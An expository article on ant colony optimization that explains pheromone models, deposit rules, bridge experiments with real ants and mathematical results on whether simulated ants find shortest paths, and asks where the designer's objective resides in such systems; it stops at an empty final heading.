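# Where the objective resides in ant colony optimization algorithms

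## How ant colony optimization works and what to ask about its objective

Ant colony optimization is a family of algorithms for finding good, though not necessarily perfect, solutions to problems with too many possible solutions to check one by one. Many simulated ants, each a short procedure that makes weighted random choices, build solutions piece by piece. They leave numerical marks on the pieces they used, which raise the chance that later ants will choose the same pieces. Marco Dorigo, Vittorio Maniezzo and Alberto Colorni introduced the first such algorithm, Ant System, in 1991. Dorigo and Stützle's *Ant Colony Optimization* lists later applications, including factory scheduling, protein folding and the routing of data packets.

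The designer of an ant colony optimization program has a definite objective, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. No ant uses the length of the whole route to choose its next step, yet the routes tend to get shorter over many rounds. It is not obvious where in the program the designer's objective is, or whether it is in any one place.

### Stigmergy

The idea of coordinating through marks comes from zoology. In 1959 Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for the behavior he had observed in termites rebuilding a nest. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) describes how workers first drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets carry pheromone, a chemical that termites can smell, and once a heap reaches a critical size, the smell draws more workers to add to it until it becomes a pillar. If there are too few workers, the pheromone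 fades between visits and no pillar forms. More generally, stigmergy is indirect coordination in which agents respond to changes that others have made in a shared environment.

Grassé's account addressed an old quarrel, which Theraulaz and Bonabeau trace in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler had treated the ant colony as an organism. Etienne Rabaud replied that each insect works as if it were alone, and that "collective" work is only individual work done side by side. Grassé proposed that the insects are linked through the half-built nest, which prompts the next worker to act regardless of who built it. Many ants coordinate in a similar way when they lay scent trails to food, and the algorithms were modeled on those trails.

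### The travelling salesman problem

Ant System's first test was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every city in a set exactly once, given the distances between them. According to Dorigo and Di Caro (1999), in *The Ant Colony Optimization Meta-Heuristic*, the problem was chosen because the ant metaphor fits it easily, researchers had already studied it heavily, and its simplicity keeps technicalities from obscuring what the algorithm does. Although the problem is simple to state, the number of possible tours grows quickly. If distances are the same in both directions, 10 cities allow 181,440 different tours and 20 cities about 6 × 10¹⁶. The problem is also NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

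An objective function assigns each complete solution a number that measures how good or bad it is. Here that number is the sum of the lengths of all the edges in a tour, where an edge is the direct connection between two cities. Computing this sum for one complete tour counts as one evaluation.

A small example shows how the length of a whole tour differs from the distances an ant can see along the way. Four towns lie on a straight road: A at kilometre 0, B at 4, C at 5 and D at 6.5. Only three different tours exist. A–B–C–D–A and A–B–D–C–A are each 13 km long, and A–C–B–D–A is 15 km. An ant that starts at C and always goes to the nearest unvisited town travels to B (1 km), D (2.5 km), A (6.5 km) and back to C (5 km), a total of 15 km, which is the longest of the three tours.

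### The general loop

Heuristic information and pheromone values both influence an ant's choices as it builds a solution. Heuristic information is a fixed local hint. For the travelling salesman problem, it is usually one divided by the distance to the next city, so ants favour nearby cities. A pheromone value is a number stored on a part of the problem, and a higher value makes later ants more likely to choose that part. The designer decides which parts carry these values, and this choice is called the pheromone model. In the standard model for the travelling salesman problem, every edge has one pheromone value, and all the values start out equal.

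Each round then begins with construction, in which every ant starts in some city and moves to one unvisited city after another until its tour is complete, keeping its own list of where it has been. It picks each next city at random, with a higher chance for edges that have a high pheromone value and a strong hint. In Ant System, two exponents set the relative weight of the two. If the designer switches the pheromone off, the ants follow a randomised version of always going to the nearest city.

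Evaporation then reduces every pheromone value by the same fraction, the evaporation rate ρ, so that the marks of early, nearly random tours fade. Next, the deposit rule adds pheromone to the edges of selected tours, which may be all the tours of the round, only the best of them (the iteration-best solution), or the best found since the start of the run (the best-so-far solution), which the program keeps in a central record. An edge's new value is (1 − ρ) times its old value, plus one deposit for each selected tour that contains it. Dorigo and Stützle require that a lower-cost tour never receive a smaller deposit than a higher-cost one.

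Many versions add an optional central step, called a daemon action, that uses information no single ant has. The program may compare all the tours in a round and add extra pheromone to the shortest, or improve the finished tours by another method before updating any pheromone.

Suppose that, in one round with the four towns, all six edges start with a pheromone value of 1.0, ρ is 0.5, and three ants each walk a different one of the three tours. The deposit rule adds 0.3 to each edge of a 13 km tour and 0.2 to each edge of the 15 km tour. The edges A–B and C–D are in both 13 km tours but not the 15 km tour, so each ends at 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. Each of the other four edges is in one 13 km tour and the 15 km tour, so it ends at 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0.

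B–C, the shortest edge on the map at 1 km, now has a lower pheromone value than A–B, which is four times as long. Each edge's pheromone value reflects how good the tours that used it were, which no single distance can show. If the rule instead adds 0.25 for every tour, whatever its length, all six edges end at 1.0 and the pheromone values no longer show which tours were short.

### Nowhere in the colony, or written into the code

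One view of such systems is that the objective is nowhere in the colony. In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen writes of real ants: "No ant calculates distances. No ant compares alternatives." On this account, the decision lies in the trail. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's similarly says that no artificial ant ever has an overview of the whole network. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (2026) gives the view some theoretical support. It models agents that follow and reinforce a chemical field, and derives local rules that can reach global optima even though no agent knows or evaluates any global quantity.

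The opposing view is that the designer wrote the objective into the update code, and evidence for this is easy to find in the standard algorithms. Dorigo and Stützle's deposit is a function of the solution, defined by how the objective function ranks solutions. Even authors who stress local rules tend to concede the point in passing. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), which applies deposit and decay to a newer kind of multi-agent system, describes complex structures arising without any agent having global knowledge. But the same passage describes pheromone trails as encoding information about solution quality, and in a standard ant algorithm that information enters the trail because the code computes each solution's quality and uses it to update the trail.

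An artificial ant can calculate the length of its own tour. In the pseudo-code in Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella's *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, an ant evaluates its solution after building it and then lays pheromone, so the result comes too late to change that tour. Dorigo and Stützle's outline moves the whole update into one global procedure. The arithmetic can be identical in both designs, so whether the evaluation happens "in the ant" or "in the centre" may depend only on how a programmer divided up the code.

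Still, the code does not always include a cost formula. Dorigo and Di Caro also describe a teaching example in which every ant adds the same constant amount to each edge it crosses, and nothing in the program measures a path. In preliminary experiments on a simple graph with a short and a long branch, this algorithm found the short one because ants on that branch arrive sooner and are the first to influence the ants walking back. It became less stable with more than two possible paths. Timing alone can therefore produce a preference for short paths, at least in easy cases, and searching the source code for a cost formula would not reveal it.

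### Three questions in place of one

"Where is the objective?" is ambiguous, then, and the two camps are partly answering different questions. At least three need separate answers:

1. Where is the cost of a solution computed?
2. Which components read the result?
3. Which component, changed alone, changes what the system settles on?

A program can compute a cost that has no effect on its search. For example, it might calculate the length of every tour and display it to the user, while its deposit rule adds 0.25 regardless of length. Heuristic information, by contrast, can influence the search without using tour length. If the designer replaces distances with road tolls in the heuristic, the ants will tend to choose roads with lower tolls.

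Only an experiment, or a calculation that stands in for one, can establish which component changes the solutions that the ants end up building repeatedly. The experiment alters one component, keeps the others fixed, and compares those solutions. A change can make the search worse without changing the kind of solution it favours. For example, an evaporation rate of 1 removes all earlier pheromone in every round and may well lead to worse tours, but it doesn't make the pheromone favour a different kind of tour. Changing the deposit rule to reward short travel time instead of short distance does, because the pheromone begins to favour quick tours.

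Examining what each part of a system computes, reads and aims for can also miss an objective that the whole system pursues. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. One part, the actor, chooses actions that the other part, the critic, predicts will earn a high reward. The critic adjusts its predictions to make them more accurate. Neither part maximizes the actual reward, but together they can behave as a single agent that does. The paper analyses such cases with causal models, which make it possible to intervene on one mechanism and work out how the others respond.

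In the four-town example, the program computes the cost of each finished tour once, by adding four distances. The deposit rule uses this cost, but the rule by which ants choose their next town uses only pheromone values and individual distances. Changing only the deposit rule, from 0.3 and 0.2 to a flat 0.25, removes the advantage of A–B and C–D. A change to the heuristic information alone would also shift the ants' choices, so a designer can steer them without changing the deposit rule.

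### Optimization pressure

Once we know what steers a system, we can still ask how much optimization pressure it applies. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process shifts the solutions it produces toward better ones for a given number of evaluations or amount of computing time. The natural comparison is a single optimizer, meaning one search procedure that evaluates solutions and decides centrally which to keep.

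Local search is the standard example. It starts from a complete tour, tries small changes, and keeps a change if the tour gets shorter. In the version called 2-exchange, each change removes two edges and reconnects the pieces the other way. This succeeds on the first attempt for the 15 km tour of the four towns, because either of the two possible exchanges gives a tour of 13 km. The search has then found a shortest tour after two evaluations.

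The colony spent three evaluations on its first round. Before that round, ants guided by pheromone alone had a 33.3 percent chance of building the 15 km tour, and afterwards the chance was 30.7 percent. The pressure is real but weak, and it builds up only over many rounds. (Where the probabilities of all solutions are known, one can also express such a shift in bits.)

A four-town example makes local search look better than it is, however. On larger maps, local search often stops at a tour that no single exchange can improve, although much shorter tours exist. Comparing ants and local search by number of evaluations may also give a different result from comparing them by computing time, because an ant has to build a whole tour for each evaluation, while local search can judge an exchange from the four distances involved. The two methods are also often combined in one program. Dorigo and Stützle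 report that for a wide range of problems, ant algorithms perform best when local search improves the ants' tours, which makes it harder to say how much of the pressure toward shorter tours comes from the colony.

A designer can also bias the search more strongly toward good tours by restricting which tours earn a pheromone deposit. According to Dorigo (2007), in *Ant colony optimization*, rewarding only the iteration-best solution creates a much stronger bias than rewarding every ant, and rewarding only the best-so-far solution creates a stronger bias still. The colony then finds good tours sooner, but it is also more likely to stagnate, meaning that all ants build the same tour and the search stops, whether or not that tour is short.

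## Ants that find short paths without measuring them

A colony of Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) usually ends up on the shorter of two paths to its food, even though the ants have no map and no central record of the best route. Two bridge experiments showed how this happens, and the designers of ant colony optimization drew on the resulting model.

### Two branches of equal length

In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge that split into two equally long branches. The ants could walk back and forth freely while the researchers recorded the percentage on each branch over time. According to Dorigo and colleagues, traffic swung between the branches at first and then settled on one. Neither branch had pheromone at the start, so the first ants chose at random. By chance a few more took one branch and left more pheromone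 there, which drew still more ants. Dorigo and Stützle report that in repeated trials the ants settled on each branch about half the time, so the bridge itself did not favour either side.

A formula based on trail-following experiments describes the choice. If U ants have used the upper branch so far and L ants the lower one, the next ant takes the upper branch with probability

P = (U + k)ʰ / ((U + k)ʰ + (L + k)ʰ)

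The constant k sets how much traffic a trail needs before it strongly influences the ants, and h sets how sharply they respond to a difference in traffic. Simulations matched the real ants' behavior when k was about 20 and h about 2. The formula uses the number of crossings in place of the amount of pheromone. This assumes that each crossing leaves the same amount and that little evaporates during the roughly hour-long experiment.

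After 15 crossings of one branch and 5 of the other, the next ant takes the busier branch with probability 35² / (35² + 25²), or 0.66. This is less than the branch's 75 percent share of past traffic, so the imbalance tends to shrink. After 150 and 50 crossings, the ratio is still three to one, but the probability is 170² / (170² + 70²), or 0.86, so the imbalance tends to grow. With h = 2, the change happens when U times L exceeds k², which is 400 here. The colony then amplifies whatever imbalance remains and ends up with a clear preference, even though neither branch is better. Agreement among the ants is therefore no evidence that anything has compared the branches.

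### How timing does the evaluating

Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, reported how ants behave when one branch is longer. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, reproduce the results of 14 experiments with a long branch twice the length of the short one. The colony selected the short branch in most of them. This can happen quickly. Drawings of one colony, which Dorigo and colleagues reprint, show the selection 4 and 8 minutes after the researchers placed the bridge.

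The choice formula contains no lengths and needs none. *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012) points out that Argentine ants lay pheromone both on the way out and on the way home. Suppose that two ants leave the nest together, one on a branch that takes one minute to cross and the other on a branch that takes two. When the ant on the short branch reaches the food, the only pheromone at that end of the bridge is its own, so it will tend to go back the way it came. After two minutes it is home and has marked the short branch twice, while the other ant is just arriving at the food and has marked the long branch once. Any ant that leaves the nest now finds more pheromone on the short branch.

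Dorigo and colleagues call this implicit solution evaluation. After four minutes, though, the slower ant is also home, and if the faster ant has stayed in the nest, each branch has two marks. The shorter branch keeps its advantage only if other ants have acted on the difference in the meantime or the faster ant has already set out again.

The longer branch can also get the head start. In 18 further experiments, the researchers added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colonies kept using the long one. This is consistent with the choice formula. If 200 ants have crossed the old branch and none the new one, the next ant takes the new one with probability 20² / (20² + 220²), which is less than 1 percent. Bonabeau and colleagues explain that the trail pheromone of this species lasts too long for a colony to switch, and that a colony occasionally gets stuck on the longer path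 even when both are open from the start, if by chance ants mark the longer one first. Colonies favour whichever path gets its pheromone early, so a short path that opens late has much the same disadvantage as a long one. Designers of artificial ants get around this by making pheromone evaporate faster than it does in nature.

### Time, distance and turning back

On a uniform bridge the shortest branch is also the fastest, so these experiments cannot show which one a colony favours. In *Fermat's Principle of Least Time Predicts Refraction of Ant Trails*, Oettler, Schmid and colleagues (2013) separated time from distance by making little fire ants (*Wasmannia auropunctata*) forage across two surfaces on which the ants walked at different speeds. Under Fermat's principle, light crossing from one medium to another follows the fastest path, which is usually not the straight one.

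In a hypothetical example, a nest and some food lie on opposite sides of a border, each 30 cm from it, with 60 cm between them along the border. Ants walk at 2 cm per second on the nest's side and 1 cm per second on the food's side. The straight route is 84.9 cm long and takes 63.6 seconds. If the ants cross the border 15 cm nearer the food, they walk 87.6 cm, but the trip takes 60.6 seconds because most of it is on the faster side.

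The fire ants' trails bent at the border in this way, and differed from the most direct path but not from the paths that Fermat's principle predicted. This is good evidence that the colony's trails favour short travel time, and that "shortest path" is accurate only where walking speed is the same everywhere. *Trails of ants converge or diverge through lens-shaped impediments* (2020) extends the comparison with optics to lens-shaped obstacles.

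In some species, the head start is only part of the explanation. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant*, gave colonies of *Lasius niger* a choice between paths of different lengths and shapes, and compared the results with mathematical models of several mechanisms. The colonies systematically selected the shorter path, and U-turns contributed much more to this than laying trails in both directions did. The share of ants that turned back depended on the length and shape of the path and on the strength of the trail. The amount of pheromone that each ant laid also varied strongly with the path's shape. In this species, individual ants therefore do some of the evaluation before they finish the trip, and trail following amplifies the small differences that result.

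An agent can respond to a path's shape without perceiving it. In *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations* (2013), researchers programmed small robots to avoid obstacles and to wander at random while tending to keep their direction. The robots could not detect a fork or measure its angles, but they behaved much like Argentine ants at both symmetrical and asymmetrical forks.

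### Random walks without a clock

Dorigo and colleagues noted in 1999 that nobody had proved, for the general case, that pheromone leads ants to the shortest path. Kious, Mailler and Schapira (2020), in *Finding geodesics on graphs using reinforcement learning*, proved it for some cases in a deliberately simple model. The ants live on a graph, a set of points joined by edges, where one point is the nest and another is the food. Every edge starts with a pheromone value of 1. One ant at a time walks from the nest, choosing each edge with probability proportional to its pheromone, and it may go back over edges it has just crossed. When it reaches the food, a deposit rule adds 1 to some of the edges it used. Pheromone never evaporates. The next ant starts only after this update, so being quick gives an ant no head start.

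Length still matters, because an ant on a long path has more chances to wander back to the nest before reaching the food. Mailler and Varin (2026), in *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs*, set out the calculation, which comes from electrical circuit theory. A path of m edges, each with pheromone value w, has a conductance of w/m. If two separate paths lead to the food, the chance that an ant arrives by one of them is that path's share of the total conductance. With paths of two and three edges and all pheromone values at 1, the conductances are 1/2 and 1/3, and the ant arrives by the shorter path with probability 0.6.

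Suppose that each ant then adds 1 to every edge of the path by which it arrived, whether that path is short or long. If s is the short path's share of the pheromone, counted per edge, the next ant arrives by the short path with probability 3s / (2 + s), which is larger than s whenever s is between 0 and 1. A share of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.6, and a share of 0.9 gives 0.93. The short path's share therefore tends to rise until almost every ant arrives by it. This mechanism resembles the U-turns of *Lasius niger* more than the head start of the Argentine ants.

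### Which deposit rules work

On graphs where paths cross and rejoin, an ant's walk may contain loops and dead ends, so the model's designer must decide which edges receive pheromone. Mathematicians have studied four rules for this. In their work, ants "find the shortest path" if the proportion of ants that deposit pheromone on any edge outside the shortest paths tends to zero as the number of ants grows.

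| Deposit rule | Edges that gain 1 after each walk | Where ants provably find the shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Every edge the ant crossed at least once | Tree-like graphs with one direct edge from nest to food |
| Loop-erased | The ant's route home if it retraces its walk and, at any point it visited repeatedly, leaves by the edge it crossed earliest | Series-parallel graphs |
| Geodesic | The shortest path from nest to food among the edges this ant crossed | The lozenge |
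| Forward-loop-erased | The outward walk, with each loop dropped as soon as the ant closes it | Every simple finite graph in which nest and food are two edges apart |

A series-parallel graph is either a single edge or smaller series-parallel graphs joined end to end or side by side. The lozenge has two routes of two edges each, plus a fifth edge between their midpoints. It is one of the simplest graphs that are not series-parallel, yet Kious and colleagues found the proof for the lozenge more intricate than the proof for the whole series-parallel family. A graph is tree-like if removing the food and its edges leaves no cycles.

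Kious, Mailler and Schapira (2021), in *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths*, showed how much depends on the deposit rule. They considered two separate paths of p and q edges, both at least two edges long, with ants that mark every edge they cross. In the long run a proportion αᵖ of the ants arrives by the path of p edges and a proportion βᑫ by the other, where α and β solve

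αᵖ + βᑫ = 1 and αᵖ(1 − α) = βᑫ(1 − β)

For paths of two and three edges, α is about 0.90 and β about 0.57. About 81 percent of the ants arrive by the short path and 19 percent by the long one, and these proportions do not improve however many ants follow. β is also the proportion of ants that cross the first edge of the long path at least once, so 57 percent enter the long path but only 19 percent finish it. The ants that turn back have still marked the entrance, and their marks attract later ants. If ants mark only the path by which they arrived, an abandoned attempt leaves no marks, and the long path's share goes to zero.

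The trace rule also fails on the lozenge, where half of the ants keep crossing the middle edge forever. That edge is not on any shortest path, and under the geodesic rule the share of ants crossing it goes to zero. The trace rule fails in a stranger way on a graph that Kious and colleagues call the cone. In this graph, the nest has a direct edge to the food and two parallel edges to a third point, which one more edge connects to the food. Almost every ant ends up arriving by the direct edge, which is the shortest path, but each of the parallel edges keeps attracting a third of the ants, which walk to the third point and back to the nest before taking the direct route.

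Kious and colleagues conjecture that the loop-erased and geodesic rules succeed on every finite graph. The most general proof so far, in *The forward-loop-erased ants walk* (Armfield and Mailler, 2026), allows a graph of any shape but requires the food to be two edges from the nest. (If the food is only one edge away, any rule that marks a single path without loops succeeds.) The proof works by controlling the pheromone on edges that touch the nest or the food. At a distance of two, those edges make up each shortest path, but at three or more there are other edges in between. Armfield and Mailler conjecture that the rule they study always works.

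These guarantees also depend on ants responding in direct proportion to pheromone. Kious and colleagues study a small graph with a direct edge and a longer way round, where ants choose according to pheromone values raised to some power. If the power is greater than 1, the colony can lock onto either route with positive probability. If it is less than 1, every edge keeps a share of the traffic. The exponent h in the bridge formula is about 2, so colonies can lock onto the wrong route, which fits the Argentine ants that occasionally got stuck. However, Kious and colleagues cite other biological studies that support a proportional response, so the right exponent for real ants is not settled.

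### A second nest

Mailler and Varin kept the ants' loop-erased rule but let each ant start at random from one of two nests. In their simplest example, the two nests and the food form a triangle with one edge on each side. Each nest has a direct edge to the food, so no shortest path uses the edge between the nests. Yet if half the ants start from each nest, a quarter of all ants continue to travel through the other nest.

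This happens because ants from each nest, while taking their own shortest path, constantly renew the pheromone on the second half of the other nest's detour. In the long run, the relative pheromone levels are 0.5 on each direct edge and 0.25 on the edge between the nests. For an ant in either nest, the direct edge has conductance 0.5 and the detour has conductance 1 / (1/0.25 + 1/0.5), or about 0.17, which is a quarter of the total conductance.

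Mailler and Varin had hoped that the model might explain how slime moulds build efficient transport networks. They looked for a sense in which these traffic levels are optimal and did not find one. For instance, lengthening each direct route from one edge to two and the connection to three halves the traffic between the nests, although the shortest routes stay the same. In other layouts, such as those where the connection is at least as long as the two direct routes combined, the ants from both nests do find their shortest paths. The same individual behavior therefore minimizes path length in some layouts, but in others it leads to traffic levels that nobody has been able to describe as a minimum of anything.

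### Tree-dwelling ants

The turtle ant *C. goniodontus* lays its trails along tangled branches and vines in the forest canopy. A field study found that these trails approximately minimize the number of junctions between nest and food, not the distance. In *Arboreal Ants Suggest Surprising Algorithms for the Shortest Path Problem*, Garg, Shiragur and colleagues (2020) later proposed a model that accounts for this.

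The model treats ants as a flow that enters at both ends of the network, from the nest and from the food. At each junction, the flow divides among the edges ahead in proportion to their pheromone. Some of the flow leaks away, representing ants that wander off to explore. Each edge then gains pheromone equal to the flow in both directions, and a fixed fraction of the total evaporates. Ants don't need to remember their routes, unlike those in the loop-erased rule, which must retrace their steps.

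If the incoming flow is steady, the colony settles on the path with the least leakage. When all junctions leak equally, that is the path with the fewest junctions. Suppose every junction loses 10 percent of its ants, and a path 10 units long has two junctions while a path 6 units long has four. The longer path delivers 81 percent of its ants and the shorter one 66 percent, so the colony settles on the longer path.

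If nothing leaks and the incoming flow keeps growing, the colony settles on the shortest path instead. Of the ants arriving at any moment, those that took a shorter path left more recently, when more ants were leaving. If the flow grows by 10 percent per step and the departing ants split evenly between two paths, a path that is two steps shorter has 1.1², or 1.21, times the arriving flow of the other. The shorter path's head start in the bridge experiments becomes permanent here because each wave of ants is larger than the last. With a steady flow and no leakage, the two paths tie in the model, and the shorter one is not guaranteed to win.

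Garg and colleagues proved both results for two parallel paths. They also ran simulations on random graphs and grids, and every run converged to the predicted path. They conjecture that the results hold for all graphs, but do not know what happens when leakage and growing flow favor different paths.

They also proved that traffic in both directions is necessary. If ants walk only from nest to food, any rule that chooses edges by pheromone alone will lead the colony to the wrong path from some initial pheromone levels, because pheromone near the nest cannot reflect anything about the path farther on. Within a broad family of choice rules, proportional choice is the only one that guarantees the best path, although growth or leakage often helped other rules find shorter or less leaky paths.

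### Where the cost is

In most of these cases, nothing computes the length of a path. A longer branch delays the ants' deposits, a longer random walk sends more ants back to the nest, and a path with more junctions loses more ants along the way. The geodesic rule is an exception because each ant must find the shortest path among the edges it has crossed, though no ant compares all the paths in the graph. *Lasius niger* is somewhere in between, because its ants adjust their turning and marking to the path they are on.

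Later ants respond to the pheromone in front of them, which combines the effects of path length, chance, and the order in which the paths opened.

Several components change which path the system settles on, and many of them are not part of the ants, so the ants' rules only partly determine the objective. A different walking surface bends the trail, and a second nest can keep ants on a useless detour. If the flow grows instead of staying steady and nothing leaks, the system settles on the shortest path instead of the one with the fewest losses. Among the ants' own rules, switching from the loop-erased rule to the trace rule is enough to make a colony miss the shortest path.

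These mechanisms are hard to use in a program for the travelling salesman problem. If the program updates pheromone only at the end of each round, it does not reinforce short tours any sooner than long ones, and ants that never revisit a city cannot turn back halfway. Every tour also has the same number of edges. Ant System instead bases the amount of pheromone each ant deposits on the length of its tour.

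## Ant System: three deposit rules compared

In *Distributed Optimization by Ant Colonies* (1991), Colorni, Dorigo and Maniezzo describe three rules for depositing pheromone that they tried before settling on one for Ant System. One rule ignores length, another uses the length of a single edge, and the third uses the length of the whole tour. The ants choose their steps by the same formula in each case, so the comparison gives some idea of how much it matters whether deposits depend on the quantity the designer wants to minimize.

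### The formulas

Ant System normally has as many ants as there are cities. An ant in city i moves to the unvisited city j with probability

p(i, j) = τ(i, j)ᵅ · η(i, j)ᵝ / Σ τ(i, l)ᵅ · η(i, l)ᵝ

where the sum runs over every city l that the ant has yet to visit. Here τ(i, j) is the pheromone value of the edge between i and j, and η(i, j) is the heuristic information, which equals one divided by the edge's length. The exponents α and β determine how strongly the ants respond to each. Suppose two edges have the same pheromone value and one is twice as long as the other. With β = 1 an ant is twice as likely to take the shorter edge, and with β = 5 it is 32 times as likely.

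Once every ant is back in its starting city, the program adds up the length L of each tour and updates every edge:

τ(i, j) ← (1 − ρ) · τ(i, j) + Σ Q/L

This sum runs over the ants whose tours contain the edge, and Q is a constant. If Q is 100, an ant with a tour of length 500 adds 0.2 to each edge of its tour, while an ant with a tour of length 400 adds 0.25. Q has almost no effect on the results, since it scales all deposits alike. The program then saves the shortest tour found so far and starts the next round. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if all the ants build the same tour.

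The early papers use ρ for the fraction of pheromone that remains, so their ρ of 0.99 is an evaporation rate of 0.01.

### What each rule needs to know

The designers named the update above ant-cycle. In ant-density, an ant adds the constant Q to every edge it crosses. In ant-quantity, it adds Q divided by the length of the edge. These two names make sense because Colorni and colleagues define a pheromone value as an amount per unit of length. An ant-density ant therefore lays the same amount on every kilometre, while an ant-quantity ant lays the same total on every edge, which leaves less per kilometre on longer edges.

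The rules also differ in their timing. Under ant-density and ant-quantity, ants deposit pheromone after every move. Under ant-cycle, they deposit it only once all the tours are complete, because a tour has no length until it is finished. Zeghida, Bounour and Khelifi (2022), in *The Ant Heuristic 'Reloaded'*, call depositing after every move "natural" and waiting "abnormal", and real ants do mark the ground while they walk. But early marking doesn't give short tours the head start that it gives short branches on a bridge, because an artificial ant needs one time step for each move, however long the edge.

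### Four cities in a square

A small example shows how the three rules differ. Four cities form a square with sides of length 2, one diagonal of length 1 and the other of length 5. (These distances are impossible on a flat map, but they could represent travel costs.) The tour around the four sides has length 8. The other two tours each use both diagonals and two opposite sides, so they have length 10.

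Suppose Q is 1 and ants build the three tours equally often. Every edge is in two of the three tours, so an ant crosses it with probability 2/3. Ant-density therefore gives every edge the same expected deposit, 2/3 per ant. Ant-quantity gives a side 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and the short diagonal 2/3, which is twice as much, although only the two worse tours contain the short diagonal.

Under ant-cycle, a side receives pheromone from the tour of length 8 and one of the two tours of length 10, for a total of 1/3 × (1/8 + 1/10) = 0.075. A diagonal receives it from both tours of length 10, for a total of 1/3 × (1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.067.

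| Deposit rule | Each side | Short diagonal | Long diagonal | Next ant's chance of building the best tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-density | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 33.3% |
| Ant-quantity | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 31.7% |
| Ant-cycle | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 36.7% |

The last column assumes that an ant starts in a random city, α is 1, β is 0, and the edges hold no pheromone except these deposits. Only ant-cycle raises the chance of the best tour above one in three, while ant-quantity slightly lowers it. Ant-quantity's deposits here are proportional to one divided by distance, so they duplicate the heuristic information.

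However, ant-cycle's advantage depends on the ants building all three tours equally often. If they start with equal pheromone values and β = 5, the short diagonal attracts them so strongly that only 4.4 percent build the best tour. The expected ant-cycle deposit is then 0.053 on a side and 0.096 on a diagonal. Even the long diagonal gets the larger amount, because every tour that contains the short diagonal also contains the long one. An edge's pheromone value reflects both how many ants crossed it and how good their tours were. Here, traffic differs much more than quality, since the best tour is only a fifth shorter than the others.

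### Thirty cities, ten runs

In *The Ant System*, Dorigo, Maniezzo and Colorni (1996) compared the rules on Oliver30, a standard 30-city test problem. They ran each rule ten times for 5,000 rounds with 30 ants, using the parameter values that had worked best for that rule. These included α = 1 and β = 5 for all three rules.

| Deposit rule | Added to each edge of the tour | Evaporation rate | Average result | Best result |
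|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-density | Q | 0.01 | 426.740 | 424.635 |
| Ant-quantity | Q / length of the edge | 0.01 | 427.315 | 426.255 |
| Ant-cycle | Q / length of the tour | 0.5 | 424.250 | 423.741 |

The evaporation rates are closer than they look. In the 1991 version of the algorithms, pheromone evaporates after every move under ant-density and ant-quantity, but only once per round under ant-cycle. If the 1996 experiment kept that schedule, an edge that no ant crossed during a round of 30 moves would lose about 26 percent of its pheromone (1 − 0.99³⁰) under ant-density or ant-quantity, compared with 50 percent under ant-cycle.

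Dorigo and colleagues attribute the result to the information in the pheromone. Ant-cycle uses global information, because an ant deposits more pheromone when its whole tour is better. The other two rules use local information, so no measure of the final result directs their search. Ant-cycle's higher evaporation rate fits this account. Early in a run the ants mostly follow the heuristic information, and a colony that later has better information benefits when the early pheromone evaporates.

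The explanation is plausible, and the square shows how it could work, but the experiment changed the timing of the updates and the evaporation rate as well as the size of the deposit. A cleaner test would keep ant-cycle's schedule and evaporation rate and give every finished tour the same deposit, whatever its length. The 1996 results also do not show how much the ten runs varied. The 1991 paper by Colorni and colleagues provides some independent support, reporting that ant-cycle reached the best-known tour of the 30 cities more often than the other rules, by a statistically significant margin.

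### Why the difference is so small

In their 1999 survey, Dorigo and colleagues describe ant-cycle's performance as "much better" than that of the other two rules, which the designers then abandoned. On Oliver30, though, ant-density's average tour was only 0.6 percent longer than ant-cycle's and within 3 units of the best-known tour, even though ant-density takes no account of length. For scale, random tours of these cities average about 1,212 in length, and always going to the nearest unvisited city gives about 587.

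Much of the reason is probably that β was 5 in all three cases. At that setting the ants strongly prefer short edges whatever the pheromone contributes, and on an ordinary map this preference usually leads to good tours. Ant-cycle needs this help too. *An investigation of some properties of an "Ant algorithm"* (Colorni, Dorigo and Maniezzo, 1992) reports an average of 427.4 for ant-cycle on the same cities with β = 1 and an evaporation rate of 0.3. That is about the same as ant-quantity's average with β = 5, so a stronger response to distance helped roughly as much here as a better deposit rule.

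The way the program reports results also narrows the gap. Each run builds 30 × 5,000, or 150,000, tours and returns the shortest, so the final selection uses tour length under every deposit rule, including ant-density. A colony that builds mostly mediocre tours can still score well if it occasionally builds a very good one, and the averages above do not measure the quality of a typical tour.

Deposits that ignore tour length can still carry some information about which edges belong together in a good tour. Dorigo and colleagues explain Ant System informally, starting with a single ant guided only by distance. Its first steps are good, but its last steps are often very long because few cities remain and it must return to its starting city. The ant that went from C to B, D and A on the straight road had this problem. When many ants build tours, most of them follow the good stretches, and the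 bad edges get pheromone only from the few ants that had no alternative.

This explanation doesn't require deposits to depend on tour length, so it should also apply to ant-density. The best ant-density run produced a tour of length 424.635, the same length an earlier genetic algorithm had reached. The explanation also fits one of the 1992 experiments, in which all 30 ants started in the same city. Ant-cycle never found the best-known tour in that experiment, and its average rose to 438.43. Ants that start in the same city are more likely to run out of good options in the same places, so their forced moves may be concentrated on fewer edges.

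### Runs without pheromone

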